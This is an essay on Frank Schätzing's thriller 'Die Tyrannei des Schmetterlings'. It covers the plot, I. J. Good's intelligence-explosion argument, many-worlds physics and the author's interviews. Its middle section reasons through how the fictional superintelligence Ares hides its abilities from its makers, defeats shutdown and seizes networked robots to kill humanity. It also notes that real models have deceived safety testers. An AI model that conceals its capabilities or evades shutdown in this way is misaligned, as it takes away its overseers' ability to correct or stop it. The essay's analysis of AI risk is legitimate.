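# Frank Schätzing's Die Tyrannei des Schmetterlings: a superintelligence thriller

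## The book and its plot

*Die Tyrannei des Schmetterlings* ("The Tyranny of the Butterfly") is a science thriller by the German novelist Frank Schätzing. The Cologne house Kiepenheuer & Witsch published it on 24 April 2018. Its subject is a superintelligence, a machine that surpasses the best human minds at practically every intellectual task. In the novel, the Californian technology company Nordvisk develops such a machine and, with its help, opens gates, devices through which people and goods pass between parallel worlds. The hero, a rural policeman named Luther Opoku, unknowingly goes through a gate while investigating a woman's death.

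### Publication

Schätzing comes from Cologne and wrote advertising copy before turning to crime novels about the city. DW's *Frank Schätzing creates an AI dystopia in latest thriller* (2018) places his later books in the tradition of the American science-thriller author Michael Crichton, because both writers take readers into fields that most people never enter. In *The Swarm* (2004), the book that made his name abroad, an undersea hive mind turns the ocean against humanity to destroy the species before it finishes ruining the planet. *Limit* (2009) is about a space elevator whose owners have grown immensely rich and want to expand their business on the Moon. Both summaries come from the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Schätzing, Frank*.

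On its page for foreign buyers, *The Tyranny of the Butterfly*, the publisher Kiepenheuer & Witsch puts sales of *The Swarm* at more than 4.5 million copies in 27 languages, and sales of all Schätzing's books at nine million. The new novel is 736 pages long and reached first place on the bestseller list of the news magazine *Der Spiegel*. BRF, the German-language broadcaster in Belgium, reported two weeks after the launch that the book had held first place ever since.

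Publishers in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Italy, Norway, Russia and Turkey bought the rights, but the list of buyers includes no English-language publisher. Nord published the Italian translation, *La tirannia della farfalla*, in 2018. English readers have only a sample, *The Tyranny of the Butterfly* (2018), Jamie Lee Searle's translation of pages 7 to 53. No full English translation seems to have followed. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in an entry last updated in November 2022, lists English editions of *The Swarm* and *Limit* but not of this novel, and DW describes this novel as untranslated in an article on *The Swarm*.

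### A massacre and a fall

The novel opens with an epigraph adapted from the mathematician I. J. Good, who called a superintelligence an "ultraintelligent machine". The story begins with Major Joshua Agok leading 120 soldiers across an African savanna in the rainy season. His country won its independence six years earlier and has since fallen into civil war. The president is a Dinka, the vice president who rose against him is a Nuer, and the army has split between them. Agok's target is a town beside an oil plant, five kilometres away across a swollen river. The town is held by a warlord named Olony, who was a government general until recently. American strategists have trained Agok's men as saboteurs and given them a few satellite photographs. The men plan to slip past Olony's militia under cover of rain and mist, because an open fight would be suicidal.

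They never reach the river. In the downpour Agok hears a scream cut short, and the man in front of him vanishes with a wet tearing sound. When the rain eases, he hears a second roar, the fluttering of many thousands of things that do not move like birds. He empties his magazine into the mist and drops the next one among the roots of a baobab. Something he has never seen before lands on the trunk beside him, and he cannot tell whether it has eyes. It leaps at his face, tears out an eye and burrows into his skull, while others settle on his body and eat him alive. Schätzing does not yet name the attackers, and the story moves to California.

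A couple canoeing on the North Yuba River see a dead woman hanging in a pine that grows out of the canyon wall. Luther Opoku of the Sierra County sheriff's department handles the case. In the novel he is the undersheriff, the second in command, although DW calls him a deputy sheriff and Kiepenheuer & Witsch call him the sheriff. An election in a few weeks will make him sheriff, and his colleague Ruth Underwood will then become undersheriff. The department has nine and a half officers for about 3,500 widely scattered people. On the morning of the death, one deputy is dealing with a missing cat and another with somebody's water valve.

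The traces at the canyon show fairly exactly what happened. The woman drove an off-road vehicle from the highway onto a forest track at night, hit a fir, jumped out and ran downhill through the mud until she broke through the bushes at the edge. A man's large boot print lies over her tracks near the drop. A second vehicle with similar tyres seems to have come and gone, and somebody has emptied her glove compartment. Marianne Hatherley, a former FBI pathologist who now runs a small practice in the county, establishes that the woman broke her neck against the tree in the fall, between midnight and one o'clock. Hatherley also finds that someone had struck the woman on the head, perhaps an hour earlier, and that she had softened the blow with her forearm. Under the woman's fingernails are skin and bits of stubble, probably from a man's neck.

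Luther believes the man chased the woman to her death, then stood at the edge to make sure she was dead. He cannot yet call it murder, and he distrusts his wish to do so. The dead woman looks strikingly like Jodie, who packed and left him eight years earlier while he stayed out on an extra patrol out of hurt pride. He accuses himself of trying to turn back time by arresting people, and this motive stays with him for the rest of the story.

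Ruth has meanwhile checked the licence plate. The car belongs to Nordvisk Incorporated of Palo Alto, in Silicon Valley. Luther knows the name from a television report on early artificial intelligence that he half watched before falling asleep.

### The Farm

The fullest account in print of what happens after these chapters is in Holger Nielen's *Philosophische Grundprobleme in der Science Fiction I*, a philosophical study of the genre that retells the plot to its last scene. The dead woman is Pilar Guzmán, a biologist who worked for Nordvisk, the world market leader in artificial intelligence. The company's owner, the programmer Elmar Nordvisk, has worked towards a thinking machine for years with a partner, Hugo van Dyke. The physicist Lars Jaeger adds in his review, *The Tyranny of the Butterfly*, that Elmar has beaten Google, Microsoft and IBM to a working quantum computer, and that his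 firm is also ahead in face recognition, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. The new computer is called Ares, short for "Artificial Research & Exploring System".

Elmar wants Ares to solve humanity's great problems, and he dreams of a peaceful, harmonious world. He is not a conventional villain. He trusts the people around him and does not see what they are doing, and much of the plot depends on this.

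Nordvisk runs a research site in Luther's district that the staff call the Farm. The German blurb in BookBeat's listing for *Die Tyrannei des Schmetterlings* places it alone in the high mountains. Luther goes there to question people and finds a huge underground complex, several storeys deep, with hidden rooms and rooms that move. He comes to suspect Jaron Rodriguez, the head of security, and chases him from level to level. During the chase he sees Pilar Guzmán alive.

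Luther Opoku first thinks that his opponents have thrown him one day into the past. He would then know what happens the next day, and he wonders whether his presence has already begun to change it. But his colleagues ask whether he had a nice holiday, though he has not been away. At home, some of his possessions are missing and there are others he has never seen. His wife, who he remembers dying in an accident many years ago, is alive. When he finds a bunch of keys identical to his own, he realizes that he has walked into the life of another Luther Opoku, whom he dreads meeting. He also starts to wonder whether he himself might be what is strange in this world.

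Luther tells his family nothing. Nielen notes that Luther feels most foreign in the short moments he spends with his wife, and that the people around him find him odd.

Rodriguez set the trap to get rid of an investigator, and van Dyke saw him spring it. Rodriguez's associate Grace Henryx, who like Luther has a double, now tries to kill Luther and narrowly fails. When they next meet, he forces her to talk. He realizes that the company is anxious to keep anyone from noticing doubles, and she tells him that he was never on the Farm if Nordvisk does not want him to have been there.

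Luther tells Elmar Nordvisk that he has travelled into the past. Elmar believes his story at once but explains that he has come to a different version of the world. He refuses to believe that his head of security has been hunting Pilar. Luther then finds the living Pilar and tells her that someone murdered her in another universe. She believes him too, and tells him that Rodriguez smuggles biological weapons. Pilar works with Eleanor Bender, Elmar's former wife, who supplies the theory behind the gates. According to this theory, some other Earths are exact copies of ours, while others are behind or ahead of it by anything from a minute to a century.

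### The trade in insects

Jaeger describes the weapons as cyborg dragonflies, bred insects with built-in artificial intelligence, and reports that villains use the products of this research in the civil war in South Sudan. This explains the African chapter, where such an attack evidently killed Agok's troop. According to Jaeger, the smugglers abuse Elmar's trust purely for money.

One end of the trade is in PU-453, the company's label for a parallel universe that resembles ours but is about fifty years ahead. In Nielen's account, Nordvisk has weapons smuggled there in enormous containers, and killer robots and killer insects have become part of a global arms race. Daily life in PU-453 looks gentle by comparison. Wherever people have a network connection, they wear the same clothes, eat the same food and listen to the same music, guided by algorithms that know them better than they know themselves.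 Medicine has overcome decay and death, and the owners of the secret program code stand above the politicians like gods.

Elmar's dream finally seems to have come true here, but he is uneasy. He meets his double and asks him whether he thinks it is his fault that the world is not as it should be.

Luther has to travel on to PU-453 because of the arms dealers. One of the company's employees then discovers that Ares is behind the smuggling, which changes the meaning of Rodriguez's actions. Jaeger's review attributes the trade to human greed, while Nielen's summary traces it to Ares. Both accounts fit if the smugglers were making money from a business that Ares directed.

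### The machine takes over

Nobody has time to act on the discovery. In PU-453 the computers stop doing their work and society collapses. Ares breaks into every other system and orders the robots to kill. Household robots attack the families they serve, and care, factory, gardening, military and fire-fighting robots join the attack. By the end no human life remains in that world, and Ares begins to create it anew.

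The machine's goals are harder to state than the people's because it has hidden its powers from its makers. According to BRF, the supercomputer at some point comes to see humanity as a disruptive factor. Elmar had built it to help humanity with its problems, but in PU-453 it removes humanity and keeps the planet as material for its own project. Nielen uses the name Ares for both the machine in Elmar's company and the power that destroys PU-453.

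Elmar, Luther, Pilar, Rodriguez, Grace and a few others flee in panic through a gate, just in time, into yet another California, this one without people. An artificial crystal forest covers the land, and in it the group finds a deserted monument of cones, pyramids, obelisks, towers and terraces, presumably the remains of a city. Here they meet Ares again. Until now Ares has been a machine that scientists study, but here the group can talk to it, and Nielen describes the conversation as a mystical experience.

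### The way home

The group splits up. Grace tries to return to her old universe with only Rodriguez, and when he refuses, she shoots him. She sets off alone, but a giant insect kills her before she gets there.

Elmar, Luther, Pilar and the rest return to the universe they left, which is home for everyone except Luther. Although this is the universe where his wife is alive, he asks Elmar to send him back to his own, and Elmar does. The novel ends when Luther arrives in the California where Jaron Rodriguez has murdered Pilar Guzmán. He now knows who killed her but still has to prove it, and Nielen wonders whether he is about to begin the whole circle again.

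## How the machine escapes its makers' control

### The epigraph and its source

In Jamie Lee Searle's English translation, the novel's epigraph reads "The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention man will ever make." Schätzing credits it "According to Irving John Good", so he presents it as a paraphrase. Good was a British statistician who broke German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. The line goes back to his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963.

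The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces the whole paragraph. Good wrote that the first machine of this kind "is the last invention that man need ever make", but he attached a condition, which is that it must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The epigraph changes "need" to "will" and omits the condition. The verb may have changed because Searle was translating Schätzing's German back into English, but that hardly explains the missing condition.

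Good's "need" means that people would be free to stop inventing once machines did it for them. With "will", the sentence becomes a prediction that would also come true if people stopped inventing because they had died out.

Good hoped for the release. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, who knew Good's friends, explains that Good made this claim because he thought the nuclear arms race, pollution and war had become too complex for human thinking and that only better thinking could save people from them. Elmar Nordvisk builds Ares with the same hope.

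### The intelligence explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human engineer. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* restates the idea, with each generation of machines creating more intelligent ones.

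The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be a poor investment, but he thought that if engineers could build it at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

Good's argument leaves open how much better each new machine is and how long it takes to build. If every generation is 10 percent more capable than the one before, the machine is more than a hundred times as capable as the first after fifty generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never reaches 20 points, however many generations follow. Machines design better machines in both cases, but only the first case is an explosion, so Good's premises don't support his claim that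 one would "unquestionably" follow.

His timing was wrong too. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces a passage in which he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was closer on what it would be made of, expecting "vast artificial neural circuitry". Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units.

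Schätzing assumes the steep version. Jaeger reports that the AI in the novel grows into a superintelligence, takes over technical progress and leaves people behind. No one manages to build the gates until then. Good had declined to predict what machines would invent at this stage: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### What the missing condition changes

The steps of the explosion describe only how capable the machine becomes. The condition about docility is the only part of Good's sentence that deals with what the machine will do with its abilities. With that condition, the sentence means that people can safely stop inventing if the machine cooperates. Without it, readers have to guess the outcome, and when the sentence opens a thriller, they will guess a bad one.

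Schätzing leaves out the condition, and Barrat remarks that writers on the subject nearly always do. The collection on organism.earth ends the sentence at "make", and so does the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), although MIRI is known for its warnings about superintelligence.

The condition is also less comforting than it looks. As Barrat points out, Good expected people to need the machine to tell them how to control it. But its advice is only worth following if the machine is already honest, and people far less intelligent than it would struggle to check whether it is. Good had been more direct in a 1959 lecture at IBM, which Stafforini quotes on his website. He said the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and he considered it important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

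By 1998 Good had lost his optimism. In a biographical note for a computing award, which Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote in the third person that he now suspected "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He believed international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. The epigraph uses "will" and omits the condition, which makes it closer to his view in 1998 than to his 1965 paper.

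### The novel's case, premise by premise

The novel makes its case through events, but they add up to an argument with five premises:

1. A company builds a self-improving machine to solve humanity's problems.
2. The machine's results become too complex for anyone to follow.
3. The machine hides its abilities from its makers for strategic reasons.
4. It comes to treat people as an obstacle.
5. By the time people understand this, they can no longer undo it.

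In the synopsis from Kiepenheuer & Witsch, Silicon Valley visionaries compete to build the first ultra-intelligent computer and want it to solve humanity's major problems. A company that wants to help people will presumably give its machine that aim, as Good advised in 1959. But a machine can still pursue something other than what its maker wants. An instruction to solve humanity's problems leaves open what counts as a solution and what the machine may do to reach it, and Elmar would have to get all of this right. Competition makes this harder, because a company that stops to check may lose its lead. In 1998 Good worried about rivalry between nations, but rivalry between companies works in much the same way.

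Jaeger is again the source for the claim that nobody can follow the machine's results, and regards this as a realistic feature of modern technology. Barrat gives the technical reason in the case of neural networks, which is that people can see what goes in and understand what comes out, but nobody understands what happens in between. Still, people rely on many things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it did. Nordvisk's staff could likewise test each of Ares's results without understanding where it came from. This approach works well for a new alloy or a mathematical proof, but poorly for a plan whose effects show up only after years, or for anything that people can try only once. It also assumes that the machine will behave the same way after the test as during it.

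The story of Ares's escape depends mostly on the premise that it conceals itself. According to Jaeger, the AI hides its properties and power from its makers for strategic reasons. A sceptic will say that this projects human cunning onto a computer, and ask why a machine should want to hide anything.

A machine needs only a goal and the ability to plan to have a reason to escape its owners' control. It will achieve less of its goal if they switch it off or change its program. A machine that plans well enough can work this out, and can also work out that owners are less likely to interfere with a machine that seems weak. It doesn't need hatred, fear or consciousness, although Jaeger notes that Schätzing gives his machine consciousness.

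A better objection is that a machine presumably does not go from complete openness to perfect concealment overnight. Its first attempts to hide things would be clumsy, and its makers could catch them. How much time they have depends on how fast the machine improves, which Good's argument leaves open. Nordvisk's engineers would get many chances to notice if progress were slow, but they may get none if it is as fast as in the novel.

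Concealment also defeats the obvious remedy of switching the machine off. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing's 1951 remark that people might keep intelligent machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing did not rely on this. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI, quotes him from the same year as expecting the machines to take control at some stage. Turning off the power helps only if people recognise when to do it, and Ares gives its makers no reason to think they should. By the time a Nordvisk employee finds out what Ares has been doing, the robots are about to attack.

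The least convincing step is the machine's change in attitude to people. Neither BRF nor Jaeger explains why it comes to see humanity as a disruptive factor. A machine clever enough to outwit everybody may well know that Elmar never meant this, but it can understand its maker's wishes without acting on them, just as a tax adviser can understand what a law was meant to achieve and still look for the loophole.

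People would also be an obstacle to a machine with other plans, since they might shut it down or build a rival. This explains why Ares would want to make people powerless, but not why it kills them all, because a machine so far ahead could probably get its way with less trouble. The massacre is there for the thriller, and the argument works without it. In Deutsche Telekom's interview *AI creates space for empathy* (2018), Schätzing describes a more modest scenario as his greatest fear, in which an AI becomes smarter than people and does not act in their best interest.

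DW reports Schätzing's view that AI could greatly improve life but could also cause irreversible disasters. A computer needs other machines to act physically, and in PU-453, the parallel universe about fifty years ahead, people no longer keep any machines off the network or any weapons under human command. Robots work everywhere, even in the army, and Ares takes control of all of them at once. People gave up their means of defence gradually, for the sake of convenience, while everything still worked. This is more plausible than the revolt itself, because no single step looks like a mistake. Elmar's group does escape through a gate, but only because they have a second Earth to go to.

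### Misuse and the insect weapons

All five premises concern loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. Much of the novel is instead about misuse, which is harm done by people who use a working AI system for bad ends. The two need different remedies. Police, courts and export controls can act against people who misuse a machine, but they are of little use against a machine that nobody can stop. Precautions against loss of control have to come earlier, when people build the machine and decide what to connect it to.

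It is unclear who, if anyone, controls the insects that kill Major Agok's troop. Shortly before the attack, Agok thinks about who gains from his country's civil war, and he can name only outsiders who supply weapons and money in exchange for prospecting rights and drilling licences. Schätzing therefore points to human dealers before the weapon appears, but he shows no one directing the attack. Someone might be steering the swarm, someone might have released it to hunt by itself, or it might have escaped.

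In Jaeger's review, the missing people are the smugglers, and their role makes the attack a case of misuse. The insects work as intended, and the fault lies with whoever sold them and whoever released them.

It is still an unusual kind of misuse, because a swarm with built-in AI goes on finding victims after its owner has made the last decision, whereas a rifle does nothing after a soldier puts it down. If the owner cannot call the swarm back, people have also lost control of it, though only of this one weapon in this one place. Nomadic herdsmen have huts across Agok's plain, but the swarm meets only soldiers in the scene, so readers cannot tell whether it would spare a herdsman or whether anyone could make it do so.

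Ares later turns out to be behind the smuggling. The smugglers may believe that they are exploiting Nordvisk's technology for profit, but their misuse of it also helps the out-of-control machine act in the world. Ares needs people to load containers and find buyers, and greedy people will do this without asking who benefits. Luther's police work is of limited help against Ares, which could replace Jaron Rodriguez if Luther arrested him.

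Loss of control is a far greater disaster than misuse. The arms trade leads to the deaths of Agok's soldiers and of Pilar Guzmán, who knew about the smuggling, while the machine's revolt kills everyone in PU-453. But misuse makes the revolt worse, because the arms race has already filled that world with killer robots and killer insects by the time Ares turns against it.

Ares was behind the trade, but the smugglers share the blame, including for the massacre in Africa, because they could have refused. People can still obstruct a machine that depends on human helpers. The novel's two dangers are connected here, since stopping the ordinary criminals early would have left Ares with the same aims but fewer means of pursuing them.

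### The premises in 2026

In the novel, machines improve machines and hide things from their makers. These two premises can be compared with the AI systems of 2026.

AI now does a good part of the work of developing AI. At the leading AI companies, models write code and run experiments for the next models, while people direct and check the work. This is the beginning of the process that Good described.

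Good's argument also requires the machine to come up with the ideas that make the next machine better. A machine that only carries out other people's ideas more quickly will speed up research without taking it over. In 2026 people still supply many of the new ideas, but in the novel Ares no longer needs them to.

Real AI models have behaved deceptively in safety tests. The testers noticed, while in the novel Nordvisk finds out about Ares too late. But such tests cannot show how often a model has deceived its testers well enough to pass.

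## Parallel worlds and the butterfly effect

Luther Opoku reaches parallel worlds through gates that have no counterpart in the AI research of 2026. According to Jaeger, Schätzing took the idea of such worlds from the many-worlds interpretation, a controversial reading of quantum theory, but does not explain in any detail how they could exist.

### Schrödinger's cat and Everett's answer

In quantum theory an atom can be in several states at once. After an hour, a radioactive atom with an even chance of decaying in that time is in a superposition, a combination of "decayed" and "intact" that physicists can calculate exactly with the Schrödinger equation. Yet anyone who checks the atom finds it either decayed or intact. Nothing in the equation selects one result, and physicists call this gap the measurement problem.

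Erwin Schrödinger imagined a cat in a closed box with such an atom and a device that kills the cat if the atom decays. A cat is made of atoms, so the same equation should apply to it. The cat would then also be in a combination of dead and alive until someone opened the box, although nobody has ever seen a cat in that condition.

The traditional answer is that measurement makes the combination collapse into a single result. Cramer (1991), in *Quantum Telephones to Other Universes, to Times Past*, compares this to a soap bubble that bursts when pricked with a pin. But the collapse has to be added to the equation, and the American physicist Hugh Everett objected to what he called "a 'magic' process in which something quite drastic occurred". In 1957 he proposed a version without collapse, in which the equation always holds, even for the person who opens the box. That person becomes part of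 the combination, finding a dead cat in one branch and a living one in another. In each branch they remember only one result, so they never notice a split. Everett spoke of "relative states". The physicist Bryce DeWitt later coined the name "many worlds", according to *Experimental tests of alternate postulates to describe excited-state decay* (2022).

If Everett was right, everything that is physically possible happens in some branch. Cramer's examples include a world in which the Persians won the battle of Marathon.

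In the synopsis from Kiepenheuer & Witsch, dead people come to life and time dissolves. Everett's theory allows for the first, because there would be branches in which Luther's wife never had her accident, but not for the second. Two branches share a past until they split, and the same amount of time has passed in both since then. Technology might advance faster in one, but neither can be the other at a later date. Eleanor Bender's Earths that are ahead of ours or behind it therefore do not fit the theory, and neither do her exact copies, since branches only count as separate when something differs between them. Her description would better fit an infinite universe in which distant Earths happen to repeat ours at different dates.

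### Why the branches stay apart

Jaeger's main objection is that the theory excludes any causal connection between parallel worlds. The reason is that the Schrödinger equation is linear. Suppose the complete state is aA + bB, where A is the world with the dead cat, B is the world with the living cat, and the numbers a and b give their weights. If U stands for the passage of time, linearity means that

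U(aA + bB) = aU(A) + bU(B).

Each world develops exactly as it would have alone. Nothing people do in B changes what happens in A, so nobody in B can open a door there.

Linearity alone does not rule out contact between branches, because the parts of a superposition can come back together and interfere, as ripples on a pond do. Physicists observe this with single atoms. *Decoherence and definite outcomes* (2012) treats this interference as a problem that Everett's theory has to solve, and the usual solution is decoherence. A cat constantly scatters light and air molecules, and each of them carries away a trace of whether the cat is alive. To bring the two branches back together, someone would have to reverse every trace. *Everettian Branching in the World and of the World* (2024) explains that the separation therefore holds "for all practical purposes", which is slightly weaker than Jaeger's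 claim that any connection is fundamentally excluded.

### Messages between branches

In 1989 the Nobel laureate Steven Weinberg published a variant of quantum mechanics with small nonlinear terms, mainly to give experimenters something to test the standard theory against. Polchinski (1991), in *Weinberg's nonlinear quantum mechanics and the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen paradox*, found that adjusting the variant to rule out a certain kind of instantaneous signal between distant places allows communication between branches of the wave function instead.

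Polchinski called this an "Everett phone", and *Unitarity and Causality in Generalized Quantum Mechanics for Non-Chronal Spacetimes* outlines how it would work. An observer measures the spin of a particle, which is up in one branch and down in the other. The observer who finds it down either flips the particle or leaves it alone. The observer who finds it up measures it again later. In Weinberg's variant, the odds in this second measurement depend on whether the first observer flipped the particle, so the first can send the second a yes or a no.

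Physicists have since looked for such leaks. In *An Improved Bound on Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, Melnychuk, Giaccone and colleagues (2024) took random bits from measurements on a quantum processor. When a bit was 1, their computer switched on a strong radio source. When it was 0, the source stayed off and the team checked for a signal with a detector cooled by liquid helium. If many-worlds is right, every 0 has a counterpart world in which the source is on, and nonlinear terms would let a little of its signal into ours. For comparison, the team mixed in bits from an ordinary computer program, which create no such counterpart.

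They found no extra signal. This does not prove that the equation is perfectly linear, but it limits how large any leak between the worlds could be. A thousand volts in one world would produce less than a billionth of a volt in the other.

There may also be a way to send messages without changing the equation at all. Violaris (2026), in *Quantum observers can communicate across multiverse branches*, describes a thought experiment with a person in a perfectly isolated laboratory and an experimenter outside who controls every particle in it:

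1. The person measures a quantum bit and splits into two versions, who go to different rooms.
2. Each version thinks of a message and writes it down.
3. The experimenter runs everything in the laboratory backwards to the moment after the split, except for the paper.
4. Apart from the paper, the two versions now differ only in their measurement result and their room. The experimenter swaps these.
5. The experimenter runs the laboratory forwards again. Each version remembers writing one message but finds the other version's message on the paper.

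Violaris concedes that one could also describe the experimenter as turning each person into the other while the messages stay where they are. Either way, the experimenter must run a human being backwards. A toy version needs only six quantum bits, and researchers have proposed putting an artificial observer inside a quantum computer. If Ares runs on the quantum computer that Elmar Nordvisk built, it would be a far better candidate than Luther.

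Polchinski and Violaris give Schätzing limited support. Contact between branches is not a contradiction in terms, and Polchinski found it bizarre without being sure that it was inconsistent. But both describe messages between branches that have split from a single measurement, while in the novel a policeman walks into another world and smugglers send containers there. Neither result gives any reason to think that matter could cross between branches, so Jaeger's objection still applies to the gates, although he states it too strongly.

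### The butterfly effect

In the butterfly effect, a tiny difference in starting conditions grows into a large difference in outcome. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across it in 1961 while repeating part of a computer simulation of the weather. He typed in numbers from an earlier printout, which showed only three of the six decimal places the computer had used, so that 0.506127, for example, became 0.506. The new weather followed the old at first, but within about two simulated months they had nothing in common.

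A much simpler rule has the same effect. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1−x), and repeat. Here are the results for two starting values that differ by one millionth:

| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.300001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087926 | 0.000020 |
| 10 | 0.043422 | 0.042968 | 0.000454 |
| 15 | 0.176954 | 0.150514 | 0.026440 |
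| 20 | 0.941784 | 0.033125 | 0.908659 |

The difference roughly doubles with each step, though unevenly, and after twenty steps the first number can no longer be used to predict the second. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about ten steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

The butterfly comes from the title of Lorenz's 1972 lecture, which asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. OPUS Kulturmagazin's *denn erstens kommt es anders* credits the title to the head of the conference. Lorenz's discovery implies that one could not trace the tornado back to the butterfly, since a forecaster would have to know about every other butterfly as well. People often take the title to mean that one could.

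The butterfly effect differs from quantum branching. In Lorenz's weather model, the starting conditions fix a single future, and the second run shows what would have happened if they had been slightly different. In Everett's theory, one starting point leads to several futures, all of them real. The mathematics also differs. The rule in the table is nonlinear, because multiplying it out gives an x² term, while the Schrödinger equation is linear.

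The plot combines the two ideas, and they are compatible. A quantum event creates two branches that differ by, say, the decay of one atom. The butterfly effect can then turn that difference into different weather, which can lead to a missed appointment or a car accident. This could explain why Luther finds a world with the same keys and colleagues but a living wife. It also means the two worlds must have split fairly recently. If they had separated a few centuries ago, different people would have met and had different children, and there would be no second Luther.

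### The title

Schätzing does not seem to have explained the title in an interview, and its meaning is not clear from the opening chapters. The African savanna in the first chapter is full of weaver ants, scavenger beetles and praying mantises, but Schätzing mentions no butterfly there. The title does not obviously refer to the insect weapons either, since Jaeger calls them dragonflies.

The title most naturally refers to the butterfly effect. The tyranny would then be the power of small accidents over people's lives and plans. Luther's memories of Jodie fit this reading. The sheriff had offered to take over the patrol that kept Luther away when she left, and his life might have changed if he had accepted. Elmar's decisions have larger consequences, and he cannot foresee what his machine will set off. Luther's worry that his mere presence is changing the future recalls Ray Bradbury's story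 *A Sound of Thunder* (1952), in which the death of a butterfly in the distant past alters the present.

### What the parallel worlds do for the AI story

Parallel worlds let Schätzing show several outcomes of the same project, while most novels about a dangerous machine have one ending, which readers are likely to take as the author's prediction. In the world where Luther meets the living Pilar, Elmar's work still looks like a success. In PU-453, people first get the long lives and the peace that Elmar hoped for, and then Ares kills everyone. Jaeger accordingly describes the end of mankind as the result of one of the novel's scenarios.

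Comparing parallel worlds is a sensible way to think about risk. Suppose ten worlds each build a superintelligent machine, and it destroys one of them. People in the other nine would see that nothing had gone wrong and might conclude that the machine had been safe. Someone who could visit all ten would see the danger, and Elmar gets a glimpse of it in PU-453.

Schätzing's parallel worlds make a poor experiment. He shows only a few of them and doesn't indicate how common each outcome is, so readers learn that extinction is possible in the story but not how likely it is. PU-453 is also about fifty years ahead, so it may show where every world with an Ares is heading rather than an alternative outcome. And Nordvisk's smugglers have been sending weapons there, so nobody can say how that world would have turned out without them.

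The gates also make the machine less believable. Jaeger finds that the story drifts into the bizarre when the superintelligence makes them possible. A superior mind might discover physics that humans have missed, but it could not make travel between branches possible if nature does not permit it. A reader who sees Ares do something apparently impossible may well decide that the rest of the danger is fantasy too.

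That would be a mistake, because Ares does not need a gate to hide its abilities or take over a network of robots. Schätzing could have set the destruction of PU-453 in Luther's own California fifty years later without changing the argument about control. But he would have lost the comparison between worlds, which is worth having in a story about risk even though it requires a less believable machine.

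## What Schätzing and his reviewers said about AI

Schätzing is more hopeful about AI in his interviews than in his novel. He expects engineers to build machines that serve people, but warns that a disaster could be irreversible. His reviewers argue about his plot and prose, but not about whether AI is dangerous.

### *Stern*, April 2018

The news magazine *Stern* interviewed Schätzing around the time of publication, and DW summarised some of his remarks on the day the novel came out. He pointed out that some prominent AI researchers were asking for state supervision of their field. DW does not report whether he supported this, but he warned that an AI disaster could be irreversible, which is a reason for such supervision.

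States often tighten the rules for a technology after something goes wrong. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the fault, the authorities change the rules and later passengers are safer. An irreversible disaster would leave nobody to benefit from better rules, so the authorities would have to act before the first accident, relying on arguments and tests. Companies would complain, with some reason, that nobody had proved the danger.

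In the novel, the official who investigates Nordvisk is a county policeman looking into a woman's death. A government inspector might have found the arms smuggling, since smuggling takes containers and accomplices. Ares would have been harder to inspect, because it hides its abilities even from the engineers who built it. But even without knowing its plans, an inspector could have limited which other machines it was connected to.

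Schätzing does not trust technology companies to supervise themselves. Jaeger approvingly quotes him as saying that he doesn't believe a word Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, says. In the novel, the founder Elmar Nordvisk does mean what he says, but the disaster happens anyway, so honest executives would not be enough to prevent it.

### Deutsche Telekom, October 2018

Schätzing gave a fuller interview to Deutsche Telekom six months later, apparently on 15 October, and the company published it in a campaign called "Artificial intelligence. Everything OK?". A companion page, Deutsche Telekom's *Frank Schätzing*, introduces the campaign by describing optimists, who hope AI will solve all problems, and pessimists, who fear it.

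A company that sells digital services has an interest in calming such fears. The interviewer asked Schätzing whether people might be afraid because they underestimate themselves. The headline, "AI creates space for empathy", comes from a hopeful part of the conversation. Schätzing may well have meant what he said, but the interviewer didn't press him on how things could go wrong.

His greatest hope was that AI would relieve people of work and leave them more time for "our humanity". He expected better diagnoses, new therapies and a better-run financial system, and he wanted machines to do the jobs that people shouldn't have to do any more. He did not think this would make anyone lazy, arguing that today's society is both the most technically advanced ever and the busiest. People would find new things to do, such as working out how ten billion people could all live reasonably well in 2050.

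He is probably wrong about the history. People in industrial countries work roughly half as many hours a year as they did in the late nineteenth century. But this helps his case, because it shows that machines can free up time. It is harder to say whether people will spend that time on one another.

Schätzing's greatest fear was a smarter AI that does not act in people's interest, but he did not expect it to come true. He said he would assume "for the time being" that people will manage to program an AI that keeps working for them even while it improves itself. He gave no reason for this assumption, and he needs one, because Elmar Nordvisk assumes the same about Ares in the novel. He conceded that a machine might develop intentions that clash with ours, and that machines would then "surely have an advantage over us".

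Schätzing also said that society cannot keep up with its own inventions, because technical progress keeps getting faster while people need a long time to adapt to each new technology. He called the inventions "self-created homunculi", after the artificial little men of the alchemists, and said they were basically superior to us.

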